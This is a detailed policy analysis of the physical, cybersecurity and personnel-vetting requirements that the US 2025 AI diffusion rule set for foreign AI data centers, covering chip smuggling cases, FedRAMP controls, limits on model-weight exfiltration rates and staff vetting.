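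The company also needed either a 24-hour roving guard patrol or a perimeter intrusion detection system, "with a 15-minute response time". The wording leaves unclear whether the 15 minutes applied to patrols as well as alarms, and whether local police could respond. An operator that chose the alarm would still have needed some guards, because the same paragraph lists PE-3(3), a cybersecurity control whose current version calls for guards at entry points at all hours.

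A fifteen-minute response is probably fast enough to limit a burglary, because an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and a small gang could not carry off many in that time. That response is too slow to stop an intruder who wants to damage equipment or plug in a small device.

Large commercial data centers usually have guards, cameras and badge-controlled doors because their customers expect them, so much of paragraph 14(f) would have changed little for a major cloud company beyond the details of its doors and alarms. BIS did not require independent proof of those details. The annual outside attestations covered the cybersecurity controls, but not the Defense Department sections or the ban on windows.

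Under paragraph 14(e), the operator had to plan its security around a review of four factors: who might attack and how capable they are (threat), where the site is weak (vulnerability), how likely an attack is (probability) and how much harm it would do (consequence). The Abu Dhabi company might have identified a smuggling ring as the threat and an unwatched loading dock as the weakness. If it put the chance of losing a $30 million shipment there at 1 percent a year, the expected loss would be $300,000 a year, which could justify another guard.

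That calculation works for the company's own losses but may understate the harm to the United States. Insurance might pay for the stolen servers, but it would not undo a Chinese military laboratory's use of them. BIS allowed companies to measure consequences in dollars, resources or effects on a mission, and did not tell them to count the damage to US security.

### Tampering and seizure

Paragraph 14(d) required software and hardware that would "detect and defeat tampering, such as illicit modification". Someone might tamper with a server by adding a device that copies data passing through it, or by replacing the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Some protection already existed in 2025. The H100, for example, can check its firmware's digital signature at startup and prove to another computer which firmware it is running.

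These tools work best against outsiders. The operator holds the chips for years and controls the machines that check them, so it has much more opportunity to tamper with them than a burglar does. BIS did not require that an outside party receive the results of the checks. Such a requirement would have made it harder for a dishonest operator to hide a modification.

Paragraph 14(c) was a single clause requiring procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not specify who might seize them. Creditors or an armed group might, but seizure by the host government is the most important case because guards cannot prevent it. Staff at the Abu Dhabi data center who resisted police with a lawful order could go to prison.

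The company could still have made a seizure less useful by encrypting its data, keeping the keys in another country and erasing any model weights when a seizure seemed likely. It could also have arranged to alert BIS and the US embassy at once. A stronger measure would have been to make the chips stop working unless they regularly received permission from abroad, but paragraph 14 did not require this, and many customers would have objected to chips that a foreign company or government could turn off. The host government might also have treated any of these steps as obstruction.

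An honest applicant could therefore promise to make seizure harder or less rewarding, but not to "prevent" it. The arrangements between governments mentioned in paragraph 12 were a better remedy because the United States could threaten to cut off future chips to the whole country, though this threat is weaker against a government that already has all the chips it wants.

### Disposal

Data centers replace chips when newer ones do the same work for less electricity. A chip that a US cloud company no longer wants may still be valuable to a Chinese buyer who cannot legally get a better one, so retiring chips creates an obvious opportunity to divert them.

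Paragraph 17 required "appropriate" and "verifiable" procedures for sanitization and disposal that kept old chips from enabling prohibited activities, including by exceeding the caps. Sanitization, or removing data, matters less for AI chips than for storage drives because a chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The restriction on exceeding the caps was more important because retired chips no longer counted toward a company's total. Without it, an operator could have written off 10,000 working chips, bought 10,000 replacements under its cap and kept all 20,000 running.

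The guidelines did not require VEUs to destroy chips. A VEU could resell them to a permitted buyer if it had any license the sale required. BIS did not say what would make disposal verifiable. The usual commercial evidence is a certificate from a recycling company, but a dishonest operator could forge or buy one. A better procedure would match each chip's serial number to the purchase records before shredding, while the number is still readable, then have an independent witness watch the shredding and keep a video of it.

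Cloud companies already take similar care with storage drives, commonly wiping or shredding them because they hold customers' data. They have much less commercial reason to destroy processors, which they can sell. Paragraph 17 would therefore have changed ordinary practice more than the requirements for guards and windows did, and its purpose was closer to preventing diversion.

### Where smuggled chips went missing

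News investigations in 2024 found widespread evidence of banned chips reaching China, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research group. The best-documented cases begin with a purchase or a shipment. In one case described by The Wire China, federal investigators allege that a Texas businessman used a Houston shell company to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo. Guards at an approved data center could not have stopped the alleged fraud, because it began with the order.

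In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead a US inspector. If the charges are true, a shipment plan written jointly by buyer and seller would have been of limited use, since people at the seller were part of the scheme. Fake equipment can also hide a diversion from an inspector who only counts boxes. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) lists shell companies, fake compliance audits and Southeast Asian intermediaries among the methods in the March 2026 cases.

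The case closest to a working data center is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that traces illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion in imports from 2022 to 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies and is suspected of smuggling some into China. If that suspicion is correct, the company moved chips that were in its own custody, which better locks would not have prevented.

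None of these cases involves an intruder stealing chips from a working data center. This is some evidence that burglary was a minor route, but the sources would tend to miss burglaries because trade records show shipments and a company that loses servers to a thief may choose not to disclose the theft. C4ADS examined only six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diversion.

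A reliable inventory would help address theft by outsiders and, if an independent party conducted it, theft by the operator. Megaspeed announced an audit in November 2026 to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

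## Cybersecurity and the protection of model weights

Someone can copy a model's weights over a network without entering the data center. BIS addressed this risk in paragraphs 14 and 15 of the 2025 guidelines. Paragraph 14 set a general cybersecurity standard for the whole data center, in addition to its building requirements. Paragraph 15 added practices specific to AI, the strictest of which applied only to *covered model weights*, the weights of the most advanced unpublished models.

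Companies did not have to comply with either paragraph until eight months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, so none ever had to pass an assessment under paragraph 14 or limit the flow of data under paragraph 15.

### NIST 800-53 and FedRAMP High

NIST Special Publication 800-53 lists about 1,000 measures, known as controls, for protecting computer systems, ranging from encrypting data to training staff. FedRAMP, the US government's program for vetting cloud services for its agencies, selects a set of these controls for each level of sensitivity. FedRAMP High is the set for systems whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm, such as those that handle police or health data.

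The High set had 410 controls when BIS wrote the rule. That count includes enhancements, which add to a basic control and carry a second number in parentheses. BIS named nine more controls:

| Control | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Grant access according to job role |
| AT-2(1) | Train staff with practical exercises, such as fake phishing emails |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get into the building |
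| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of banned programs and block them |
| CM-11(2) | Let only users with special privileges install software |
| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center, a team that watches for attacks and responds |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at entry points around the clock |
| PM-3 | Budget money and staff for security |
| PS-7 | Apply security rules to contractors' staff |

BIS listed nine controls to add to the FedRAMP High set, but PS-7 was already in it, so BIS added only eight, for a total of 418. Another of the nine, CM-7(4), conflicts with CM-7(5), which the High set includes. CM-7(4) has an operator allow every program except those it has banned, while CM-7(5) has it block every program except those it has approved. An assessor would probably have accepted the stricter CM-7(5) alone, but BIS did not say that it was enough.

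Some controls in the baseline directly addressed the theft of weights, including those for preventing data from leaving the network and for detecting hidden transfers in outgoing traffic. The baseline also included CM-8, an inventory of the system's components, which had some value against diversion because an outside assessor would have reviewed it every year. This was the closest BIS came to requiring an independent count of the chips. But assessors usually check only a sample, and chips that an operator sold before installing them might never have entered the inventory.

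Much of the rest had little to do with chips or weights. FedRAMP (2026) lists 409 controls for Class D, its successor to the High level. Thirty-five of them concern contingency planning, and others cover emergency lighting, fire and water damage. A US agency needs these controls because it must keep the service running. A flood in a server hall in Abu Dhabi would harm the owner and its customers, but it would not give a barred party access to computing power.

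#### The HIGH rating for weights and techniques

FIPS 199, another NIST standard, rates information as low, moderate or high on three counts: the harm if outsiders read it (confidentiality), if someone alters it (integrity) and if its users cannot reach it (availability). Paragraph 14(a) required operators to rate advanced model weights, and the secret techniques used to train advanced models, as HIGH on all three.

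The ratings for confidentiality and integrity are easy to justify, since a thief could run a stolen model and a saboteur could plant hidden behavior in one. The rating for availability is odd, because a company that loses the only copy of its own weights loses a great deal of money but does not strengthen a foreign military. Keeping backups at another site, the usual way to ensure availability, also gives a thief more places to look. To protect weights, the research organization RAND (2024) recommends keeping them in a small number of centrally managed locations.

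RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training techniques are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. Most employees who know these techniques work in an AI developer's offices. Securing the data center would have protected only the techniques stored there.

### The annual attestation

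Under paragraph 14(b), a Third-Party Assessment Organization (3PAO) had to attest each year that the operator met the NIST controls. A 3PAO is an independent assessor, usually a private firm, that FedRAMP recognizes as competent to examine cloud services. The 3PAO also had to have certified at least one FedRAMP High provider. The operator then had to make the attestation available to BIS.

The operator did not need FedRAMP's own approval. That was sensible, because one of the main routes to approval requires a US agency to authorize the service first, and the Abu Dhabi company might not have had a US agency as a customer. But the wording of the requirement was vague. The Bureau of Industry and Security's website summarized it as "compliance with FedRAMP High for chips and data security". The regulation itself required compliance with NIST 800-53 "in a fashion certified as appropriate" and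 "consistent with" FedRAMP High, without specifying who would decide what was appropriate.

Even so, the attestation was the best check in the guidelines, which otherwise relied mostly on operators' own reports. Its main weakness was that it did not cover paragraph 15. An outside assessor would have checked the NIST controls every year, down to the emergency lighting, but the operator would have judged for itself whether its protections for model weights were good enough, including those on the connections through which a thief could extract the weights.

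#### A moving standard

BIS cited FedRAMP High without giving a version or date, and FedRAMP then changed. NIST released a minor update to its catalogue in August 2025. On June 24, 2026, FedRAMP launched new rules that sorted services into Classes A to D and replaced the term "authorization" with "certification". Cloud companies could adopt these rules from July 2026, and those on the older route must follow them from January 2027. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* showed that the 2025 guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. If BIS had been enforcing them, an operator with an annual assessment that summer would have had to work out whether "FedRAMP High" now meant Class D.

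The two lists of controls are nearly identical, so that question alone would have been easy to settle. A newer route to certification, FedRAMP 20x, would have been more difficult because a company on this route demonstrates its security through a set of indicators that it tests automatically. It is unclear whether BIS would have accepted such indicators in place of the NIST controls it had named. For Class D, the company needs at least four automated tests for each indicator and 18 months of past results, although a service too new to have those results need only set up a way to collect them and agree to do so.

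Another question was who should set the standard. If paragraph 14's requirements changed whenever FedRAMP's did, an office that serves US agencies buying cloud services would in effect have been rewriting the conditions for chip exports. FedRAMP described one set of proposed changes as a way to lower the burden on cloud companies. That is a reasonable aim for government software, but it may not suit a large cluster of controlled chips in the Gulf.

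Some proposals were stricter, however. For High systems, FedRAMP proposed an option under which companies would check sample machines for flaws every day and evaluate what they found within two days. The existing rule called for monthly scans. FedRAMP also proposed that companies document any nationality requirements for outside staff under PS-7, one of the nine controls that BIS named.

Freezing the standard as of January 2025 would have avoided unexpected changes, but operators would have had to keep complying with a version that FedRAMP was abandoning. BIS could have cited a dated version and updated the citation after reviewing each change.

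### Binding advice, usage logs and dedicated machines

Paragraph 15 first required VEUs to comply with all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an advisory information sheet that the National Security Agency (NSA) published with other US and allied agencies in April 2024. VEUs also had to take the recommended actions for every goal the sheet cited from a list by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. CISA wrote those goals as a voluntary minimum for organizations such as utilities and hospitals, and they include basic steps like changing default passwords.

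Most of this is good advice. The NSA sheet, for example, recommends isolating the storage of model weights and hardening the interfaces through which people or programs access them. But the sheet is guidance for readers to adapt to their own circumstances, so it is hard to audit whether a company has complied with it.

The NSA sheet also addresses organizations that run AI systems built by someone else. The Abu Dhabi company might only rent chips to customers who install their own models. It could then protect the machines and the network, but it could not test a customer's model or monitor its behavior without looking into the customer's work. BIS made no exception for companies that only rent out chips.

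Paragraph 15(b) required operators to "establish accountability for usage" by keeping logs, including logs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and of access through other companies' software. This was the requirement in the paragraph most relevant to diversion. A log of accounts, machines and hours could show that an unknown customer had rented 5,000 chips for two months, which would suggest a large training run, even if the operator never saw the customer's data. The logs would have replaced some of the information that BIS lost when it stopped requiring reports on each customer's use.

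The logs' usefulness would have depended on their detail, which BIS did not specify. A log might contain only an account name and a monthly bill. If a Chinese company rented chips through a Singaporean intermediary, that record would look like an ordinary sale. Paragraph 15 also did not require anyone to send the logs to BIS, although paragraph 11 required VEUs to produce records on request.

The remaining requirements, in paragraph 15(c), applied only to covered model weights. Operators had to store them on devices that did not serve other organizations or hold their data. Cloud companies often run several customers' work on one machine, and a flaw in the software that keeps customers separate could let one read another's data. The requirement would have added little burden for very large models. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so running a one-terabyte model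 already takes two whole servers.

### The six-month test

The weights of large models take up so much space that a thief who has broken into the system needs either a fast connection out or a lot of time to steal them. BIS used this fact in the most original part of the guidelines.

The operator had to review every interface through which anyone could reach covered weights, "directly or indirectly". This includes an engineer's login and also a chatbot, because the weights produce its answers. For each interface, the operator had to work out the rate at which it needed to send out information for its legitimate purpose, monitor the flow and prevent it from exceeding that rate. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the interface had to be a "narrow, well-defined API", meaning a software connection that accepts only a few kinds of request.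 The operator also had to review such an interface thoroughly and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so one terabyte spread over six months is about 63 kilobytes a second.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 63 kilobytes a second is roughly 16,000 tokens a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, about 320 people using a chatbot at once would reach the threshold. A busy commercial service can easily exceed that.

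The test therefore allowed an interface to be fast if it could do only a few simple things, such as accept a question and return an answer, so companies did not have to slow down their chatbots. A more flexible interface, such as a login that lets an engineer run any program on the weights, had to be slow. This was a practical compromise, because an engineer who can run any program may be able to copy the weights with one line of code, while a user who can only ask questions has no command for copying a file.

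#### Problems with the test

The result depends on how an operator measures the size of the weights. RAND advises assuming that a thief will copy a compressed version, since models still work fairly well at four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, compression to four bits cuts one terabyte to 250 gigabytes. RAND suggests a larger safety margin, treating the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size, because stealing only part of some models may be enough and thieves may find ways to shrink the weights further.

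| Size to steal | Rate that extracts it in six months | Tokens per second, at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (full copy) | 63 kilobytes a second | 16,000 |
| 250 gigabytes (4-bit copy) | 16 kilobytes a second | 4,000 |
| 100 gigabytes (RAND's tenfold margin) | 6 kilobytes a second | 1,600 |

BIS did not specify which size to use. An operator that used the full size could have run a flexible interface at just under 63 kilobytes a second, and a thief could have used it to steal the 4-bit copy in about six weeks.

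What the interface returns also matters. Some services return the chosen token along with the probability the model gave to each alternative. If a model has 130,000 possible tokens and each probability takes two bytes, the full set is 260 kilobytes for each token generated, and the service would cross the threshold at one token every four seconds.

A third problem is that BIS applied the test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces, each just slow enough to avoid the stricter requirement, could together leak the full weights in about 18 days. A limit on the building's total outbound data rate would have closed this gap.

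Even a narrow interface is difficult to secure. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight on request, which someone can run repeatedly until they have them all. An attacker can also train an imitation on a model's answers, which is called distillation. The amount of text this takes has little to do with the size of the weights, so a rate limit based on that size would not reliably stop it. BIS required operators "to prevent model extraction attacks", but RAND described defenses specific to AI as young and less reliable than ordinary security measures. An operator could honestly have promised only to make such attacks harder, as with the seizure of chips.

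RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and reported a "heated debate" about whether to limit output at all. Some considered output limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm users without stopping thieves.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study, published about eight months before the diffusion rule, defines five security levels (SL) for model weights by the attackers each could probably stop. SL1 covers attacks by amateurs, and SL2 covers attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

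| Measure | 2025 guidelines | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High controls | All VEU data centers | One measure at SL4; no certification needed |
| Dedicated machines | For covered weights | SL3 |
| People with access | According to job role; no maximum | SL3: at most 50 people with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies |
| Limits on output | Whatever rate the interface legitimately needs | SL3: under 1% of the weights a year for some interfaces. SL4: about 5% a year in total, enforced by hardware |
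| Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it | Not required | SL4, when available |
| Independent layers of defense | No number set | Two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 |

BIS required some SL3 measures and one major SL4 measure, but not enough to reach either level. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one way in. A data center that met paragraphs 14 and 15 would probably have stopped most ordinary criminals. There is much less reason to think it would have stopped Chinese intelligence, although China was the main target of the chip controls. Several of RAND's experts would have been more optimistic. The experts' opinions ranged from believing that SL3 would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

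BIS had a good reason not to copy SL4, because a commercial data center could not operate under its limit. Five percent of a terabyte is 50 gigabytes, which over a year allows about 1,600 bytes a second. That is 400 tokens a second, enough for eight people using a chatbot at the speed assumed above. RAND says that more research is needed to set the limit. An interface at the threshold of the six-month test could send out the equivalent of the full weights twice a year, 40 times as much as SL4 allows, and could go faster if it was narrow enough.

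SL5 was further away, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Work since then has largely consisted of designs and proposals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for data centers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built facility for running trained models, with devices that let data pass in only one direction. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, calls for a national program to reach that level.

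#### No equivalent duty in the United States

When BIS published the diffusion rule, no general federal requirement made US data centers protect model weights in this way. FedRAMP applied to companies that sold cloud services to federal agencies, not to developers that kept their own weights in US data centers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centers, which policymakers mostly treated like other data centers.

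The diffusion rule did not change this for weights that stayed in the country, because it controlled exports. It did extend paragraphs 14 and 15 to some facilities that were not VEUs, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Under an exception for companies based in listed allied countries, such a company could receive covered weights abroad without a license only if it stored them in a facility that met both paragraphs, as well as the staff requirements in paragraph 18.

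A US developer could therefore have kept a model in Virginia under whatever security it chose, but would have needed an annual assessment and a review of every interface to use this exception for a copy in Abu Dhabi. The difference is partly justified because a foreign government could enter the building in Abu Dhabi, and US courts would have less power to help. But a hacker in China can attack either site over the internet. If the copy in Virginia was easier to steal, strict rules for the copy in Abu Dhabi would have done little to protect the model.

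### Cost and fit abroad

No reliable figure exists for what paragraph 14 would have cost a foreign AI data center, because none ever had to comply. The cost would also have depended on which controls the company already had. A large cloud company already uses most of them somewhere in its business, while a new operator would have had to write hundreds of procedures and hire people to carry them out.

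For the largest projects, cost alone was probably a weak objection to the security requirements. A national VEU that bought 40,000 H100s at around $30,000 each would have spent $1.2 billion on chips. If controls and assessments cost $10 million, they would have added less than 1 percent to that amount. Delay mattered more, because an operator whose chips sat idle while it waited for an assessor could have lost far more than the assessor's fee.

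The fit was a more serious problem. FedRAMP wrote its requirements for companies that serve the US government, and some of them make little sense elsewhere:

- Several controls concern the identity cards that US federal employees use to log in, which nobody at the Abu Dhabi company would have.
- The schedule for rechecking staff refers to US security clearances.
- Companies must configure their systems according to US Defense Department guides where these exist.
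- The High version of one control, SA-9(5), confines sensitive data to the United States, its territories and places under US jurisdiction.

Taken literally, the last of these would have excluded almost every data center the program was meant for. BIS presumably expected assessors to overlook such mismatches, since it asked only for security "consistent with" FedRAMP High. But it gave them no list of exceptions, so two assessors could have reached different conclusions about the same data center. US cloud companies would also have had an advantage over local rivals, because they had experience with FedRAMP and already knew the assessors.

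There was still a good case for using an established standard. Judging each applicant's own security plan, as the 2024 program required, is slow and hard to do consistently. NIST's catalogue was public and detailed, and some firms already knew how to test for compliance with it. BIS had no team of cybersecurity inspectors, so without those firms it would have had to rely on the operators' word. The main international alternative, ISO 27001, is more familiar to foreign companies but gives them more freedom to choose their controls, which would have made certified data centers harder to compare.

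These are strong arguments for requiring outside assessment against a fixed list, but they do not show that the list had to be FedRAMP High. BIS could have published its own dated selection of controls from NIST's catalogue, left out those that suit only suppliers to US agencies, and had the assessors also examine the interfaces to model weights.

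## Vetting of staff, owners and suppliers

A technician with a badge and an administrator's password can get past most locks and network controls. A supplier may be able to do the same through a software update, and an owner can order the staff to let someone in. BIS addressed these risks in the 2025 guidelines, which covered staff in paragraph 18, ownership in paragraph 13, military and intelligence ties in paragraph 2, and investments, suppliers and Chinese stakes in paragraph 3.

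No company ever had to meet these conditions. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, records that the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. Paragraph 18 would otherwise have applied from January 15, 2026, the same date as the cybersecurity rules.

### Who could enter without an escort

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its "corresponding systems". BIS probably meant only staff and contractors, but the literal wording also includes the cloud service, so the plan would have had to cover every customer employee who logged in.

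For people who could enter the data center without an escort, BIS set specific rules:

- People on the Treasury Department's sanctions lists could not have this access.
- People who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of Macau or an arms-embargoed country could not have it either. The same applied to people who had worked for a party on the Entity List or a US sanctions list.
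- People who had worked for any other organization with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country needed extra vetting. The operator had to look for continuing ties, obligations or other reasons to act for an organization based there.

The security case for vetting is fairly strong. In the preamble to the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with an approved company in an allied country, and that a thief could send stolen model weights anywhere in the world instantly. A former intelligence officer may still have contacts in the service, and the service may also be able to pressure the officer's relatives at home.

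BIS's exclusions covered access to "the VEU data center", and BIS mentioned systems only in the sentence about the vetting plan. The exclusions might therefore not have applied to a former Chinese army officer who managed the servers remotely, though that person could do far more damage than an electrician in the server hall. An operator could have closed this gap in its own vetting plan, but BIS did not clearly require it to.

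### Three employment histories

#### A former conscript

Suppose an electrician in Abu Dhabi is from Lebanon, an arms-embargoed country, and did a year of compulsory military service there in 2000. BIS set no time limit on past employment, so a job held 25 years ago counted as much as a recent one. BIS also did not define "employment", so the electrician could argue that conscription does not qualify, but a cautious operator would probably have refused unescorted access anyway.

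The risk in this case seems very small, especially since the United States has funded and equipped the Lebanese army for years. The rule would also have excluded an Afghan officer who fought beside US troops before 2021. The standard form for a US security clearance asks whether applicants have ever served a foreign government or army, but officials weigh the answer instead of rejecting everyone who says yes. A US citizen who was once a Lebanese conscript could therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still need an escort in the server hall.

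An escort is reasonable for an electrician who visits twice a year, but a technician who works there every day would need a second employee to watch them. Technicians subject to the exclusion would therefore often have lost their jobs.

#### A former engineer at an Entity List company

A network engineer who worked for Huawei from 2012 to 2016 would also have needed an escort. The US government added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, but BIS applied the exclusion whether or not the employer was listed when the person worked there. This exclusion is easier to defend than the conscript's, because the engineer has relevant skills and may have former colleagues who want the information. Even so, nine years after the engineer left, an individual review would probably be a better guide to the risk than the employer's name.

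Paragraph 18 did not mention parent companies. The United States added the Chinese electronics company Wingtech to the Entity List in December 2024, but not its Dutch chip-making subsidiary, Nexperia. Because Nexperia's headquarters are in the Netherlands, a former Nexperia engineer would apparently have needed neither an escort nor extra vetting.

In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to certain affiliates. It then suspended that change from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026, with the possibility of an extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Even if the change were in force, it would be unclear whether an affiliate that faced the same restrictions but was not named on the list counted as a party "on" it.

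#### A former employee of an unlisted Chinese company

A software developer who used to work for an unlisted online retailer in Hangzhou could have had unescorted access after extra vetting. The operator might have asked whether the developer still owned shares in the retailer, owed it money or had agreed to return. BIS did not specify how much vetting was enough or which ties disqualified someone, so two operators could have reached opposite decisions about the same person.

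This approach is more sensible than a flat ban, but it fits badly with the rule on government work. That rule would have denied unescorted access to someone who had taught for a year at a Chinese state school, yet a senior engineer from an unlisted Chinese AI developer, who would know much better what to steal, could have had it.

### Employment instead of nationality

None of these outcomes depended on citizenship. A Chinese citizen who had only ever worked for British companies needed no extra vetting, while a British citizen who had worked for Huawei could not have unescorted access.

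BIS made a similar choice about model weights. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export to that person's country. According to the text in AGORA, companies based in listed allied countries did not need a license to show covered weights to their permanent regular employees. The Abu Dhabi company did not have this exemption, so it might have needed a license to show a Chinese citizen on its staff weights that a US cloud company could show a Chinese employee without one.

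The sample conditions that BIS published in the Federal Register in 2024 banned all access by people currently "working for" a party or country of concern, with no exception for escorted visits. They did not mention former employees.

| Person | 2025 guidelines | 2024 sample conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanese conscript, served in 2000 | No unescorted access, if conscription counts as employment | No restriction |
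| Former Huawei engineer | No unescorted access | No restriction |
| Former employee of an unlisted Chinese company | Extra vetting | No restriction |
| Current employee of an Entity List company | No unescorted access | No access |
| Chinese citizen with no such employment | Ordinary vetting | No restriction |

The 2024 conditions were examples, and BIS could have written stricter ones into a company's approval letter. Their focus on current employers was better suited to preventing diversion, since a person who still works for a barred party has an obvious reason to help it. But the conditions would not have excluded someone who resigned from a Chinese intelligence service the week before applying.

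### Insider threats

Checking employment histories does little to stop a spy with a clean record, and an intelligence service would probably choose someone with one. The check also depends on applicants answering honestly, because an operator in Abu Dhabi would struggle to confirm past employment with a Chinese ministry.

Paragraph 18 therefore also required a program for "detecting, assessing, disclosing, and managing insider threats" that followed CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. The guide, which CISA wrote as voluntary advice, recommends that an organization form a team from several departments, give staff a way to report concerns, and assess each case before deciding how to respond. At a data center, warning signs might include an engineer who copies unusually large files or a warehouse worker who keeps correcting the chip inventory.

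The case of Linwei Ding shows why monitoring after hiring matters. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. According to the indictment, his involvement with two Chinese companies began about three years after Google hired him, so a check of his earlier jobs could not have revealed it. The indictment also describes a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. An operator could detect this by comparing badge records with login locations.

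BIS told VEUs to pay particular attention to insiders who could give others access or enable prohibited uses. This focus is sensible because an account manager who knowingly signs up a front company can divert computing power without physical access to the chips. But BIS did not specify who a company should tell about a threat, or require an outside assessor to examine the program.

### Conflicts with employment and privacy law

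BIS had reason to avoid a test based on nationality. Foreign defense companies had long complained that US rules on military goods made them screen workers by nationality, which could violate anti-discrimination law in their own countries. In 2011, the State Department let them instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel or continuing business there. The extra vetting in paragraph 18 resembles that approach, but the paragraph's exclusions differ from it because they apply whether or not any contact continues.

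A test based on employment can still create legal problems. Poland is a useful example, since it was not on the list of allied countries and a Polish company would therefore have needed national VEU status. It would also have had to follow EU law:

- *Privacy.* Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer may process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. A condition in a US export approval does not qualify. The company could have relied on its "legitimate interests" instead, but it would have had to show that the checks were necessary and did not override the employees' own interests. That is harder for a job someone held 25 years ago.
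- *Data transfers.* BIS could demand a VEU's compliance records under paragraph 11. If these included vetting files, the company would have had to find a lawful way to send its employees' data to a US agency.
- *Discrimination.* EU law also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage. People of Chinese origin are much more likely than others to have worked for a Chinese employer. The company could have defended the rule as a proportionate way to protect security, and a court might have accepted that for former intelligence officers more readily than for former schoolteachers.

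The legal risk was probably lower in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates' labor law bans discrimination on grounds including race and national origin, but it does not list past employers. In addition, most foreign workers there come from countries such as India, Pakistan and the Philippines, which are not under a US arms embargo.

The guidelines contained no exception for conflicts with local law. A company could have asked BIS to accept another arrangement or moved the affected employee to a job outside the data center, but neither BIS nor a local court was certain to agree.

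The public docket for the diffusion rule held 67 comments by May 16, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). The most prominent industry opponents objected to the rule as a whole. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export controls, names Nvidia as the most notable critic.

### Owners and lenders

Under paragraph 13, a VEU had to ensure it had no factors of *foreign ownership, control or influence* (FOCI) related to Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS borrowed the idea from the rules for US companies that handle classified information. Under those rules, officials ask whether a foreign interest has the power to direct a contractor's decisions, even if it has never used that power.

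The test applied to the VEU and to all its parents and subsidiaries. BIS also named several matters to consider, including:

- the company's financial health;
- counterintelligence concerns about managers and owners;
- any record of unauthorized technology transfer;
- security agreements between the governments involved.

Financial health is relevant to vetting because a company close to bankruptcy has a strong reason to sell its chips or accept a rescue loan from a Chinese bank. The lender might then have as much influence as a large shareholder.

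Citizenship did matter in this paragraph, because the counterintelligence concerns included managers' and owners' connections to nationals of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A chief executive with a Chinese business partner might have attracted questions that a technician with the same connection would not.

The ownership test was closely related to preventing diversion. The export rules already treated a data center with a Chinese parent company as Chinese, but a minority owner with two board seats or a large loan can also influence where computing power goes. Vetting staff would do little to prevent diversion if such an owner could appoint the head of security.

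In the defense system, however, a US contractor with a foreign owner can often keep its clearance by limiting that owner's power, for example by putting independent US citizens on its board or giving them the owner's voting rights. Paragraph 13 offered no such remedy and, read literally, allowed no FOCI factors at all. BIS probably did not intend that reading, because paragraph 3 required VEUs to report Chinese stakes, which would be pointless if every stake disqualified them.

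### Ties to armies and intelligence services

Paragraph 2 required the VEU, its corporate family and their personnel in their professional capacities to have no ties to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users", including research agreements and joint activities. Such ties are a concern because a company that already develops software with the Chinese army has a reason to supply it with computing power and a ready way to do so.

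The wording of paragraph 2 was much too broad. BIS took its definitions of the two terms from other sections of the EAR, which describe armed forces, national police and intelligence organizations in general terms. The restrictions in those sections apply to particular countries, but paragraph 2 borrowed the definitions without naming any. Read literally, it would have disqualified the large US cloud companies, which sell services to the Pentagon, and any Gulf company that worked with its own country's army. BIS probably meant only the armies of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, because in the same rule it narrowed the data-center application's question about military ties to those countries.

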